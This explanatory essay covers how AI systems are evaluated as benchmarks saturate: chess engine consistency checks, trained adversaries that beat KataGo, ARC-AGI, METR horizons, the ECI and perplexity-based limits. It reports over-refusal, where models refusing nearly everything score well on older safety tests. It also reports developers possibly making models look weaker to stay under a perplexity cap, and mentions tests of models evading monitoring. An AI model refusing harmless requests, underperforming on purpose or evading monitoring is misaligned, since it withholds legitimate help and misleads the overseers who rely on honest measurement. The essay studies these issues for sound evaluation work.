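Fluri and colleagues state this as a general rule. Let *f* be the engine's evaluation, *P* a relation between positions and *Q* a relation between evaluations. They choose *P* and *Q* so that the true evaluations always satisfy *Q* when the positions satisfy *P*. The engine is consistent if

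*P*(*x*₁, *x*₂, …) ⟹ *Q*(*f*(*x*₁), *f*(*x*₂), …)

for all positions. They tested Leela with four such checks:

- **Forced move.** If a player has only one legal move, playing it should not change the evaluation.
- **Board transformation.** If there are no pawns and neither side can castle, rotating or reflecting the board should change nothing.
- **Position mirroring.** Swapping the two sides' positions should change nothing for the player to move.
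- **Recommended move.** The evaluation should stay about the same after the engine's own preferred move.

Leela's evaluations run from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. A difference of 0.5 is large, equal to the gap between expected scores of 50% and 75%. For three of the checks, the researchers took 400,000 positions from a database of games. The board-transformation check uses positions without pawns, which are rare in master games, so the researchers generated 200,000 at random and recorded the largest difference in evaluation among seven rotations and reflections.

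| Check | Difference above 0.05 | Above 0.25 | Above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board transformation | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Recommended move | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Forced move | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Position mirroring | 0.4% | 0.01% | below 0.01% |

Large failures were rare, occurring in 0.03% of 400,000 positions, or about 120. In one position from a master-level game, Leela estimated Black's chance of winning at 68% and recommended a rook move. After that move, its estimate fell to 0% because the move let White force checkmate.

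Leela examined 400 positions for each of these evaluations. Examining eight times as many reduced the number of failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. If that trend continued, eliminating 99% of the failures would take between 160 and 6,000 times as much search.

Random sampling is a poor way to find the worst failures. Fluri and colleagues instead used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters positions and keeps those that produce the largest differences in evaluation. With Leela examining 1,600 positions per evaluation, the share of board transformations with a difference above 0.75 rose from 0.01% to 0.09%. The method improved the search only for severe failures, as the share with a difference above 0.05 fell from 15.0% to 8.9%.

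Fluri and colleagues also found failures of all four checks in Stockfish, but such failures may depend on how deeply the engine searches. In *Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines*, Martin, Khelladi and colleagues (2025) repeated an earlier experiment that had used similar checks on Stockfish. According to *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), they reproduced that experiment's failures at the original search depth of ten half-moves, but Stockfish became much more consistent when it searched deeper. Martin and colleagues conclude that this kind of testing is not yet effective for finding faults in Stockfish. The failures at ten half-moves are real, but they may not reflect how the engine performs in normal use.

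Passing the checks proves even less, because an engine that evaluated every position as 0 would pass all four and be useless. A real engine could also make the same mistake in a position and its mirror image and still pass that check.

Fixing one kind of inconsistency may not fix others. Fluri and colleagues asked the language model GPT-4 for the probability that an event would happen and, separately, that it would not. The two answers should add up to 100%, but in 10.9% of cases the total was off by more than 20 percentage points. Instructing the model to consider both questions together reduced that share to 2.9%. But the share of cases where it gave very different answers to rewordings of the same question rose from 12.5% to 17.3%.

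### Opponents trained to exploit one program

A program's rating reflects its average results against the opponents it has played. Its worst-case strength is its expected score against whichever possible opponent does best against it. Researchers can look for such an opponent by training one specifically to beat the program.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary against KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. The adversary started with a random network and played against fixed copies of KataGo, beginning with early, weak versions and moving on to stronger ones. It learned only from its own moves. During search, it queried KataGo's network to predict the replies, but it had no access to the network's weights.

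The first adversary tricked KataGo into ending the game too early. The researchers blocked this trick and trained a second adversary, which lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and letting it be captured. In Go, a player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The second adversary won 97% of games when KataGo's search was set to 4,096 visits per move (roughly, the number of positions examined), a setting at which KataGo plays far above the best human level. At ten million visits, the adversary still won 72%, so KataGo's worst-case score at that setting was no more than about 28%.

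The adversary loses even to amateurs, so its wins reveal a specific fault in KataGo. Human experts have learned to exploit the same fault without a computer's help. Such a fault would barely lower a program's rating. For example, a program that scores 90% against each of 99 opponents and 3% against one adversary still averages 89.1%.

KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions with such rings. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) tested this defence and two others. One alternated for nine rounds between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up information about the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly.

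| Defence | Visits per move | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 version | 512 | 91% |
| Ring positions in training, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds, final adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds, separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds, separately trained adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

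The defences helped somewhat. The version trained on ring positions never lost to the original adversary, and extra search stopped one of the new ones (the 4% in the table). But each defended program still lost many games to some newly trained adversary, and training the adversaries often took a small fraction of the computing used to train the program. Most of the attacks used rings again, with variations that people find easy to handle. The exception, in the first row, tricked KataGo into giving away two stones for no benefit. The transformer failed too, which suggests that the convolutional network did not cause the weakness. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play training did, because a program that plays only copies of itself may never learn to punish a mistake they all share.

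Tseng and colleagues propose three standards for a robust program, because requiring that no opponent can ever beat it would be unrealistic. The program should not make losing blunders that a person would avoid, training an adversary against it should take a lot of compute, and it should be able to overcome its weaknesses by searching more. None of the defended programs met the first standard. A program that met the second could still have weaknesses, because a failed attack may only mean that the attacker's training got stuck.

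### Blocked positions

People can see some of Stockfish's faults without any special opponent. The essay *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* shows a position in which White has extra pieces but no way through. Even a beginner can see that Black will draw by moving the king back and forth. Stockfish evaluates the position as winning for White until its search gets close enough to a draw under the fifty-move rule. A consistency check would probably miss this, because Stockfish would make the same mistake in the mirrored position and its evaluation would hardly change after one more move.

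A reader of the essay explained that the fault persists because such fortresses are rare. Stockfish's developers test changes by having the program play games, and detecting fortresses improves the results too little to justify the extra complexity. The reader thought it would be easy to build a slightly weaker version that handled fortresses correctly, and noted some recent progress.

A rough calculation supports this explanation. A fix that saves half a point in one game in a thousand is worth about a third of a rating point. With 90% draws, as in Stockfish's tests before 2021, this gain would take about 400,000 games to reach twice the typical chance variation. If the fix also slowed the engine slightly, it could weaken the engine overall. The acceptance test measures average strength, so it can reject a change that corrects an obvious error.

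Learned evaluation alone doesn't remove the problem, but different training can help. *Diversifying AI* (2023) tested AlphaZero on blocked positions named after the physicist Roger Penrose, and the standard version misjudged them. A version that also played training games starting from such positions correctly evaluated the original Penrose position as a draw.

### Judges weaker than the players

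*Computers choose* (Guid and Bratko, 2006) ranked fourteen world champions by how far their moves fell short of the choices of Crafty, a chess engine weaker than several of them. The ranking covered more than 37,000 positions from their title matches, and Capablanca came first. When Guid and Bratko estimated how the champions would do in equally complex positions, Vladimir Kramnik came first instead, because Capablanca had tended to play simpler positions.

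Riis objected that the method measures how closely a player resembles Crafty. Ranking engines this way would put the version of Crafty used as the judge first by definition, and might put engines much stronger than Crafty in reverse order. He cited a bishop move by Kasparov that he considered crushing. Crafty scored it more than two pawns below its own choice and did not rank it among the twenty best moves.

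Guid and Bratko replied with a simple model. Suppose every position has one best move and *n* inferior ones. A player finds the best move with probability *p* and the engine with probability *c*, and both choose at random among the inferior moves when they go wrong. If their mistakes are independent, the engine agrees with the player in a share of positions equal to

*p*′ = *pc* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*)/*n*

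With *c* = 0.7 and *n* = 10, players who find the best move 90%, 80% and 70% of the time score 63.3%, 56.6% and 49.9%. These scores are too low, but their order is correct. *p*′ rises with *p* whenever *c* is greater than 1/(*n* + 1), so even an engine that found the best move only 10% of the time would rank the players correctly, given enough positions.

That result depends heavily on the assumption that mistakes are independent. To put Riis's objection in numbers, suppose the 70% player makes the same choice as the engine in 30% of positions, right or wrong, and the rest of that player's mistakes are independent. The player's agreement with the engine rises to about 65%, above the 90% player's 63.3%, although the player is no more accurate than before.

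The ranking could therefore change if real engines share enough mistakes with particular champions. In a follow-up published by ChessBase, Guid and Bratko repeated the analysis with three stronger engines and at search depths from 2 to 12 half-moves. Capablanca ranked above Max Euwe, and Euwe above Wilhelm Steinitz, with every engine and at every depth. Closer comparisons were less stable. Crafty ranked Anatoly Karpov above Kasparov, but the much stronger Rybka 3 ranked Kasparov above Karpov and also rated Bobby Fischer considerably higher.

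This makes it unlikely that Capablanca's lead is merely a result of Crafty's style. But the engines may have shared weaknesses, and a stronger engine doesn't make the positions the champions faced equally difficult. ChessBase's *Ranking chess players according to the quality of their moves* describes a later ranking in which Jean-Marc Alliot used Stockfish on a supercomputer to evaluate 26,000 games by world champions. That largely removes the objection that the engine was too weak, but Riis had argued that even much stronger engines would favour safe positional players over attacking ones.

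A weak judge's mistakes may average out over thousands of moves, but to identify one particular mistake, it needs an answer that others can verify, such as a forced checkmate. *Impartial Games* (2022) describes a game against Stockfish 12 in which Leela overlooked a forced checkmate in five moves. Conventional engines search short lines more completely than Leela does and typically find such a mate almost at once, so even one much weaker than Leela can expose the mistake.

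### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

An expert who disagrees with a superhuman engine may simply not understand its move. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tested whether top players could learn ideas from AlphaZero. They looked for patterns in its network's internal activity that distinguished the lines it chose from worse alternatives. They kept the patterns that contained information absent from human games and that another program could learn to use, then selected positions to illustrate each one.

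Four grandmasters took part: Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. They first solved a set of puzzles, then studied AlphaZero's analysis of the same puzzles, and finally solved new ones based on the same ideas. The published percentages correspond to the following numbers of correct answers.

| Grandmaster | Before studying | After studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
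| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

Together, the grandmasters improved from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. If the two sets of puzzles were equally hard, that gain is a little over twice the typical variation from chance. Practice or easier puzzles could explain part of it, because no comparison group solved both sets without seeing AlphaZero's analysis. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's own move, so the scores measure agreement with AlphaZero, not whether the moves were objectively best.

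The players' comments show that experts can sometimes evaluate a move they would not have found, if they can see the variations behind it. In one position, AlphaZero moved a bishop forward to provoke a pawn move and then retreated it, leaving a weakness in Black's position. A grandmaster had moved the bishop directly to its final square. After seeing the analysis, the same player called AlphaZero's move clever and explained why the pawn move helped White.

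This did not always work. One grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in an early puzzle about giving up a pawn to gain space, but rejected its move in a later puzzle on the same idea. Schut and colleagues also report that players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes on the final puzzles but chose a different one.

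## What replaces a saturated benchmark outside games

Chess testers could replace fixed positions with games because the rules determine who won. General AI models write software, answer scientific questions and draft reports, and most of that work has no comparable rule for judging the result. Their testers have tried several replacements for saturated benchmarks, each of which removes one limit of the old tests but has drawbacks of its own.

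| Replacement | Limit it removes | What testers give up |
|---|---|---|
| Harder questions | Questions too easy for the best models | Comparison with old scores |
| Refreshed questions | Leaked answers | A fixed test that anyone can rerun |
| Questions that current models fail | Questions too easy for the best models | Fairness to the models used as a filter |
| Unsolved problems and optimisation | The need for a human answer | Broad coverage and a simple percentage |
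| Length of task | A score with no meaning outside the test | Cheap tasks, since people must be timed |
| Many benchmarks on one scale | The ceiling of any single test | Detail about separate abilities |
| Perplexity | The need for tasks and graders | A direct link to useful work |

### Harder questions of the same kind

According to the newsletter Understanding AI, scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering dozens of academic subjects, rose from 43.9% for GPT-3 in 2020, when the test appeared, to 86.4% for GPT-4 in 2023, 88.7% for GPT-4o in 2024 and 90.2% for GPT-4.1 in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so the practical ceiling is near 93%. Gains were much smaller after 2023, and AI companies eventually stopped reporting MMLU scores. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, was a harder test in the same style. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's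 Next?* (2026) says GPQA remained useful for a remarkably long time but was clearly saturated by May 2026.

The ARC-AGI tests followed one another faster. In May 2025, Chollet and colleagues reported that OpenAI's o3 scored 3% on the second version. By November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 95.8%, according to ARC Prize, the organisation behind the tests. The third version, ARC-AGI-3, uses game-like environments. When it launched in March 2026, people could solve all of them, while the leading models scored below 1%. Eight months later, Astra scored 100% with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one.

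The choice of setup thus changed Astra's score by almost 30 points. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026), gives 79% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on the standard setup. That puts Fable nearly nine points ahead of Astra, but their order could change if each ran with software adapted to it. One perfect score doesn't make the test saturated under Akhtar and colleagues' definition, because on the standard setup the two models still differ and neither is at the ceiling. At launch, every leading model scored below 1%, so the test could hardly rank them.

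### Whether benchmarks wear out faster

MMLU scores took about five years to rise from 43.9% to 90.2%. ARC-AGI-2 scores rose from 3% to 95.8% in 18 months, and ARC-AGI-3 scores rose from under 1% to 70.3% in eight months on the standard setup. These cases suggest that benchmarks are saturating faster, but they are a few prominent examples, not a representative sample. *EvalSafetyGap*, which draws on 373 studies, does not try to work out how long benchmarks lasted before testers replaced them.

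Faster AI progress is indirect evidence that benchmarks will saturate sooner. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its combined scale of ability has grown about 90% faster since April 2024 than before. At that rate, a test covering a fixed stretch of the scale would last roughly half as long. Test writers can offset this by starting with harder questions or covering a wider range of difficulty.

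Benchmark lifetimes are hard to measure directly because recent benchmarks haven't had time to last long. Any test that appeared in 2025 and was saturated by the end of 2026 lasted less than two years, whatever the trend. An average over saturated tests leaves out the durable tests from 2025, which are still in use. A fair comparison would take all the benchmarks published in each year and measure the share still useful after, say, 18 months. Akhtar and colleagues found that 42.9% of benchmarks less than two years old were saturated, which is a start, but the comparison also needs a matching figure from several years earlier.

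### Fresh questions and questions that models fail

LiveBench draws its questions from recent sources, so that developers can't already have trained their models on them, and scores the answers objectively. New questions don't necessarily separate the best models, though. In Akhtar and colleagues' data, LiveBench scores still bunched at about 79%.

A score of 70% in July may not show the same ability as 70% in January, because the July questions may be harder. Testers can check by running an older model on the new set. Suppose a model that scored 70% in January scores 60% in July. In the simplest form of item response theory, a newer model that scores 70% in July is 0.44 logits better than the older one, equivalent to about 77 Elo points. Testers can also carry over some unpublished questions as a common reference. However, developers withdraw old models from service, and questions that stay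 in use longer are more likely to leak.

Adversarial collection selects for difficulty instead. Testers try candidate questions on current models and keep the ones the models get wrong. Epoch AI chose its chess puzzles the same way, keeping those that a weakened Stockfish failed to solve.

Keeping only the questions that a model fails biases the benchmark against that model. Suppose models A and B each solve 70% of the candidate questions and their failures are independent. If testers keep only the questions that A failed, A scores 0% on those attempts and B scores 70%, although they are equally good. Real models share many failures, which shrinks B's advantage without removing it. Filtering with several models spreads the disadvantage among them but still favours models that were not used as filters.

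Filtering also raises the share of questions with errors in the answer key, because a strong model fails few of the sound questions. Experts therefore have to check the remaining questions especially carefully.

Strong models get some questions wrong for less interesting reasons. In May 2026 GPT-5.5 Pro still regularly missed one question from GSM8K, the school maths test. Epoch AI notes that people get it wrong too and compares such slips to human cognitive biases. These slips may also matter little in practice, since a model working on a larger task has more chances to notice its mistake. SimpleBench tries to measure this weakness systematically, and within a year and a half models came close to the average human score on it.

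### Tasks without a human answer

According to Epoch AI, the tasks in older reasoning benchmarks met four conditions: they used only text, took experts no more than several hours, were easy to grade, and were harder for models than for experts. Epoch AI suggests creating new benchmarks by dropping at least one of these conditions, which usually makes them slower and more expensive to build.

A benchmark that drops the text-only condition can still be easy to build. Epoch AI's staff laid out and labelled the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture, gave models the manual, and asked which step each part first appears in. The best models scored around 40%, while informal trials suggested that people could finish in well under half an hour. Such a test works as long as models are worse at interpreting images than text.

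Longer tasks leave more room for improvement, but not always for long. On GraphWalks, which tests whether a model can keep track of a very large amount of text, Claude Mythos scored 80% where earlier models had scored below 40%. Epoch AI expects more room for improvement in long runs of a card game, in which a player should get better with practice, and in the hardest software projects, such as writing a compiler that works as well and as efficiently as those in common use.

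When answers are hard to grade, testers can use judges from fields where people already grade one another's work. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, official judges marked AI solutions by the same criteria as human ones. Epoch AI suggests doing the same with conference paper awards, law reviews and short-story contests. These tests are closer to real work than multiple-choice questions, but they bring back the problem Manheim described. Once a system writes better law articles than the editors can, the editors' verdicts may no longer show how much better the system is.

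The remaining condition, that experts must be better than the models, matters most for superhuman systems. *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, a benchmark from Epoch AI, does not require this. People have tried and failed to solve each of its problems, but a program can check a proposed solution. This is possible when a problem asks for an object with certain properties, because checking whether a candidate has them can be easy even if nobody knows how to find one that does.

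Testing systems on unsolved problems removes both the answer key and the limit of human ability, but makes the results hard to turn into a ranking. Suitable problems are difficult to devise, so there are few. If one system solves one problem out of twenty and another solves two, the difference could easily be chance. A problem may also have no solution of the kind the test asks for, and once a solution is published, the problem cannot be used to compare later systems. Epoch AI accepts that a simple accuracy score may not suit such a test, and values each problem as a case study.

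Optimisation tasks give finer results, and they can still measure progress after a system passes the human result, because a better solution gets a better score. PostTrainBench tests how well AI systems carry out the later stages of training a language model, ALE-bench tests how well they program engines that solve constraint problems, and AlgoTune tests how much they can speed up numerical programs.

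A test without a top mark can still have a practical limit. Every calculation has some fastest program on a given machine, and improvements shrink as systems approach it, much as rating gaps shrink near perfect play. With open-ended scores, the method of averaging can also change which system ranks first. Suppose one system makes nine programs twice as fast and a tenth program 100 times as fast, while another makes all ten three times as fast. The first system has the higher ordinary average, 11.8 to 3, but the second has the higher geometric average (the tenth root of the product of the ten speed-ups), 3 to 2.96.

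### The length of task a system can finish

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR times people on a set of tasks, runs the model on the same tasks, and fits a curve relating the model's success rate to the logarithm of the human time. If the curve gives 80% success on 15-minute tasks and 20% on four-hour tasks, the horizon is one hour, which is midway between them on a logarithmic scale because it is four times 15 minutes and a quarter of four hours.

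A horizon of one hour means more to most people than a score of 62%, and testers can add longer tasks without starting a new scale. But *Anthropic is going all in on ability without intelligence* argues that METR's short tasks tend to be easy ones such as web searches, while the long ones tend to need specialist knowledge and harder problem-solving, as in machine-learning programming. A rising horizon may therefore reflect better knowledge of programming as well as a greater ability to keep working on a long task. To separate the two, testers would need long tasks that are easy at every step and short tasks that are very hard.

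The scale also becomes uncertain when models can complete most of the longest available tasks. Suppose the longest tasks in the set take people 16 hours and a model completes 80% of them. With the curve from the example above, success falls from 80% to 50% when tasks become four times as long, so the horizon is 64 hours. If the curve is half as steep, the same fall requires tasks 16 times as long, and the horizon is 256 hours. The data contain no tasks of either length, so the estimate depends on the assumed shape of the curve. Testers can pay people to complete longer tasks, but timing a month of work is expensive, and testers can't time people on work that people can't do.

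METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

### Many benchmarks on one scale

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) takes a different approach, in which each benchmark only has to be useful for a while. It uses item response theory to estimate an ability for every model and a difficulty for every benchmark on a single scale. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) is built on this method.

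Suppose an old test has a difficulty of 0 and a new test has a difficulty that testers don't yet know. For simplicity, suppose also that scores on both rise with ability at the same rate.

1. Model A takes only the old test and scores 50%, so its ability is 0.
2. Model B scores 88% on the old test, so its ability is 2.
3. Model B scores 27% on the new test, which must therefore have a difficulty of 3.
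4. Model C takes only the new test and scores 73%, so its ability is 4.

Models A and C have no test in common, but the scale puts them four units apart. On the old test, C would have scored about 98%, too close to the ceiling to measure its ability well. In practice, the method fits all models and tests at once, so one odd result matters less than in this example. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of the method, it can estimate a model's ability from any subset of the benchmarks, so developers don't have to run every model on every old test.

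As with Elo ratings, the numbering is arbitrary. Epoch AI has put the best models' yearly improvement at about 0.6 units, roughly the distance from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5, and at 16.6 points on its current numbering. It estimated Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, at 154.0, with a range from 151.5 to 158.4, which is about five months of progress at the usual rate. The range extends further above the estimate than below it, as one would expect if the model did so well on many of the tests that its scores put only a weak upper limit on its ability.

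The scale itself saturates if the best models reach the ceiling of every benchmark in the collection, because their places on it become as uncertain as C's would have been from the old test alone. To prevent this, someone must keep adding harder tests, and enough models must take both old and new ones to link them. Errors and leaked answers in the individual benchmarks also carry over into the combined score.

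Using a single number also means assuming that models differ mainly in one general ability. When they have different strengths, the number depends on the mix of tests, just as an Elo rating across several games depends on the mix of games.

Progress sped up in 2024 on both the joined scale, the ECI, and the task-length scale, METR's time horizon, but by different amounts. Epoch AI finds that it accelerated by 90% in April on the ECI and by 40% in October on the time horizon. Since the two scales use different tasks and units, the speed-up is more certain than its size.

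### Perplexity

In late November 2026, OpenAI proposed a measure that needs no tasks. OpenAI's chief scientist argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that developers should compare models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. According to The Next Web, the company's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, then proposed that AI developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, with perplexity as a possible measure.

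*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) illustrates how perplexity is calculated with the sentence "I really like chocolate". A model assigns a probability to each possible next token, given the words so far. Suppose it gives "really" a probability of 0.2, "like" 0.5 and "chocolate" 0.01. The negative natural logarithms of these numbers are 1.61, 0.69 and 4.61. Their average, 2.30, is the log-perplexity, which researchers also call the loss. Raising *e* to that power gives a perplexity of 10, which is equivalent to an average uncertainty of ten equally likely tokens. If a better model gives "chocolate" 0.08 and the other words the same probabilities, its perplexity is 5.

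When a model is scored on predicting the next word of a text, the text supplies the right answers, so nobody has to be better than the model to score it. The model's error can keep falling below human level, but it can't reach zero, because even a perfect predictor can't know which of several reasonable words a writer will choose. Nobody knows how low the error can go.

Pachocki regards pretraining, in which developers first train a model to predict a huge body of text, as the main source of the model's intelligence, which later methods merely harness. Prediction is equivalent to compression, since a file needs fewer bits for a word the model expected. In the example, "chocolate" takes about 6.6 bits with the weaker model and 3.6 with the better one. Pachocki therefore thinks progress in compression is key to understanding progress in AI. He proposes common limits, based on perplexity "and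 other measurements", that developers would not cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

OpenAI published results for 13 models tested on internal code that it had kept out of training. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year from February 2026. This means perplexity fell by about 2% a year in the first period and 14% a year in the second.

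Perplexity did not reflect much of OpenAI's progress during the slow early period. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar perplexity, though they were released almost three years apart. OpenAI's models improved greatly in those years, mostly through training after pretraining, particularly reinforcement learning that rewarded successful answers and taught the models to reason at length.

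#### Kaplan's objections

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026), which published Anthropic's own loss curve. He called loss an excellent research tool, for example for forecasting a model's strength after pretraining, but objected to using it as a limit. The figures behind his objections, reported in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal 2026), combine OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI.

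| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

The first three models have almost the same loss, but their index scores differ by up to 22 points. If Anthropic's version of the index uses the same units as Epoch AI's, that gap is about 16 months of progress at the usual rate. A limit on loss alone could have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing o3, which is more capable. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have nearly equal losses but score 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a lower bound on a model's abilities but not an upper one.

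*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) also summarises Kaplan's view that a limit would give developers an incentive to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own. Developers could also use the delay to find better training methods.

These figures show that perplexity is not a complete measure of a finished model. They are weaker evidence against Pachocki's proposal, which includes other measurements. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, note that he had already listed advances outside pretraining among the proposal's difficulties. GPT-4.5 also scores ten points above GPT-4o, and neither was trained as a reasoning model. Lower loss therefore seems to go with greater ability when the later training is similar.

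Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated how much progress perplexity misses, using 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. At a given perplexity, their ECI scores rose by 6.9 points a year, while the best open models overall improved by 13.3 points a year. About 52% of the progress therefore happened without any improvement in perplexity, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% to 75%. Ivanov infers that a cap could at most halve the speed of progress if the result also holds for the leading private models, though the interval allows for a somewhat larger or smaller effect. The slowdown could also be smaller because developers under a cap would put more effort into methods it doesn't restrict.

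#### Comparing and manipulating the number

Perplexity depends on how a model divides text into tokens. If another model splits "chocolate" into two tokens whose combined probability is still 0.01, the total of the logarithms remains 6.91 but is averaged over four tokens instead of three. Perplexity then falls from 10 to 5.6, although the prediction is no better. Ivanov corrected for this, but OpenAI may not have when it changed how it divided text between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Developers also test on different private data. Kaplan therefore compares only the shapes of the two companies' curves, not their heights. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily provide a shared set of texts.

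The choice of text may also matter. The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that OpenAI's curve partly reflects the test data, since recent models have trained more on code. Ivanov's results were similar for code, web pages and other text, which makes a large effect less likely in general, though still possible for OpenAI's small private sample.

*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves that the model with the lower perplexity isn't always the more accurate one, because perplexity also depends on confidence. Suppose two models answer ten yes-or-no questions. Model A gives the right answer a probability of 0.6 every time, so it gets all ten right, with a perplexity of 1.67. Model B gives the right answer a probability of 0.99 nine times and 0.4 once, so it gets one wrong, but its perplexity is only 1.11.

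Limiting perplexity would also give a developer near the limit a reason to make its model look weaker, whereas chess programmers tuned their programs on test positions to look stronger. In an extreme example from Larsen and colleagues, a model that never writes the letter Z assigns that letter zero probability, so its perplexity on ordinary text is infinite, however capable it is. Auditors would notice that trick, but a developer could also choose training data that worsens perplexity less obviously. Larsen and colleagues still support a limit as one part of a broader agreement, provided a reasonable third party enforces it.

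Kaplan would use a capability score such as the ECI, direct tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research, and would have outside auditors check the numbers. The ECI includes the effects of reinforcement learning, which perplexity misses, but unlike perplexity it needs a steady supply of unsaturated benchmarks. Developers could reasonably publish both scores, and a divergence between them would show roughly how much of a model's improvement came after pretraining.

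### More valid or only harder

A harder benchmark can separate the best models again without measuring the intended ability any better. Desai and colleagues' comparison of 56 benchmarks gives some reason to think this is common. They tested whether one ability estimate for two benchmarks predicts a model's answers as well as a separate estimate for each. For tests of knowledge and reasoning, the single estimate worked almost as well. Replacing a saturated knowledge test with a hard reasoning test may therefore produce much the same ranking, spread over a wider range of scores.

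The open models among the 53 ranged from half a billion to 685 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Large differences in general ability can make most rankings agree, and Desai and colleagues did not remove this effect. Knowledge and reasoning might be easier to tell apart among models of similar overall strength. The main findings held separately for models released before and after October 2024.

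Desai and colleagues examined what made two benchmarks rank models alike, using tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal. Sharing a scoring format had about twice the effect of nominally testing the same ability (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). When they distinguished only between tests marked by a language model and all others, the effect of format rose to 0.526, and nominally testing the same ability no longer made rankings more alike.

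When a replacement benchmark uses written answers and a language model as the judge, a change in the ranking is hard to interpret. The new test may measure a different ability, or the judge may give higher scores to some models' style. Having experts mark a sample of the same answers would help to tell which.

Desai and colleagues left out tasks with several turns, tests that need human graders and tests whose data are not public. That excludes many long tasks and expert-judged work, so the results can't show whether Epoch AI's recipe produces more valid tests. Such tasks do measure ability more directly, since solving an open mathematical problem is mathematical research, while answering an exam question shows only that a system might be able to do it. But a few problems chosen because a program can check the answers may still be poor evidence about mathematical research in general.

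A new benchmark can measure something its predecessors missed, as tests of over-refusal do. Older safety tests checked whether models refused harmful requests, so a model could do well by refusing almost everything. Researchers then wrote tests of whether models wrongly refuse harmless requests. In Desai and colleagues' data, models that did better on the older tests tended to do worse on the new ones. The makers of other benchmarks could run a similar check by testing some of the 53 models in that data and comparing the rankings.

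## Whether a capable system can design a better metric itself

Many replacements for a saturated test still need people to write harder questions, which gets more difficult as systems improve. An alternative is to have capable systems design the tests, which involves writing the questions, judging the answers, and deciding what is worth measuring. A system may be good at one of these jobs and unsuitable for another.

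The argument for handing over the work has five premises:

1. A useful test needs questions close to the ability of the systems it compares.
2. A capable system can write such questions.
3. People or programs with less ability can check the answers.
4. The system that writes the test doesn't favour itself.
5. The questions measure what people care about.

If all five hold, a capable system can design a better test than people can. The first is well supported, because questions that are far too easy or too hard for a system give little information about that system. Whether the other four hold depends on the field and on who does which job.

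### Openings chosen by engines

Chess testers have let engines select test positions for years. Stefan Pohl's unbalanced openings consist of moves that people have played, but an engine's evaluations determine which lines enter the set. For the second version, released in January 2021, Pohl replaced Komodo 14 with KomodoDragon 1.0, which was about 200 rating points stronger and spent 15 seconds evaluating each of 400,000 positions. Pohl reports in *Unbalanced Human Openings V2.00 released* that the new set gives "somewhat better" results, meaning slightly larger rating gaps between engines, and he credits the stronger evaluations. This suggests that a stronger system can select a better test, but the evidence is weak because the announcement gives no figures comparing the two versions.

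KomodoDragon doesn't seem to have gained from choosing the openings. Stockfish 12 led it by 28 points over 1,000 games from a balanced set, and by 58 points over 1,000 games from openings that KomodoDragon had selected. Unbalanced openings widen most rating gaps, so the larger lead could hide a small bias. But such a bias is unlikely because each engine plays every opening from both sides.

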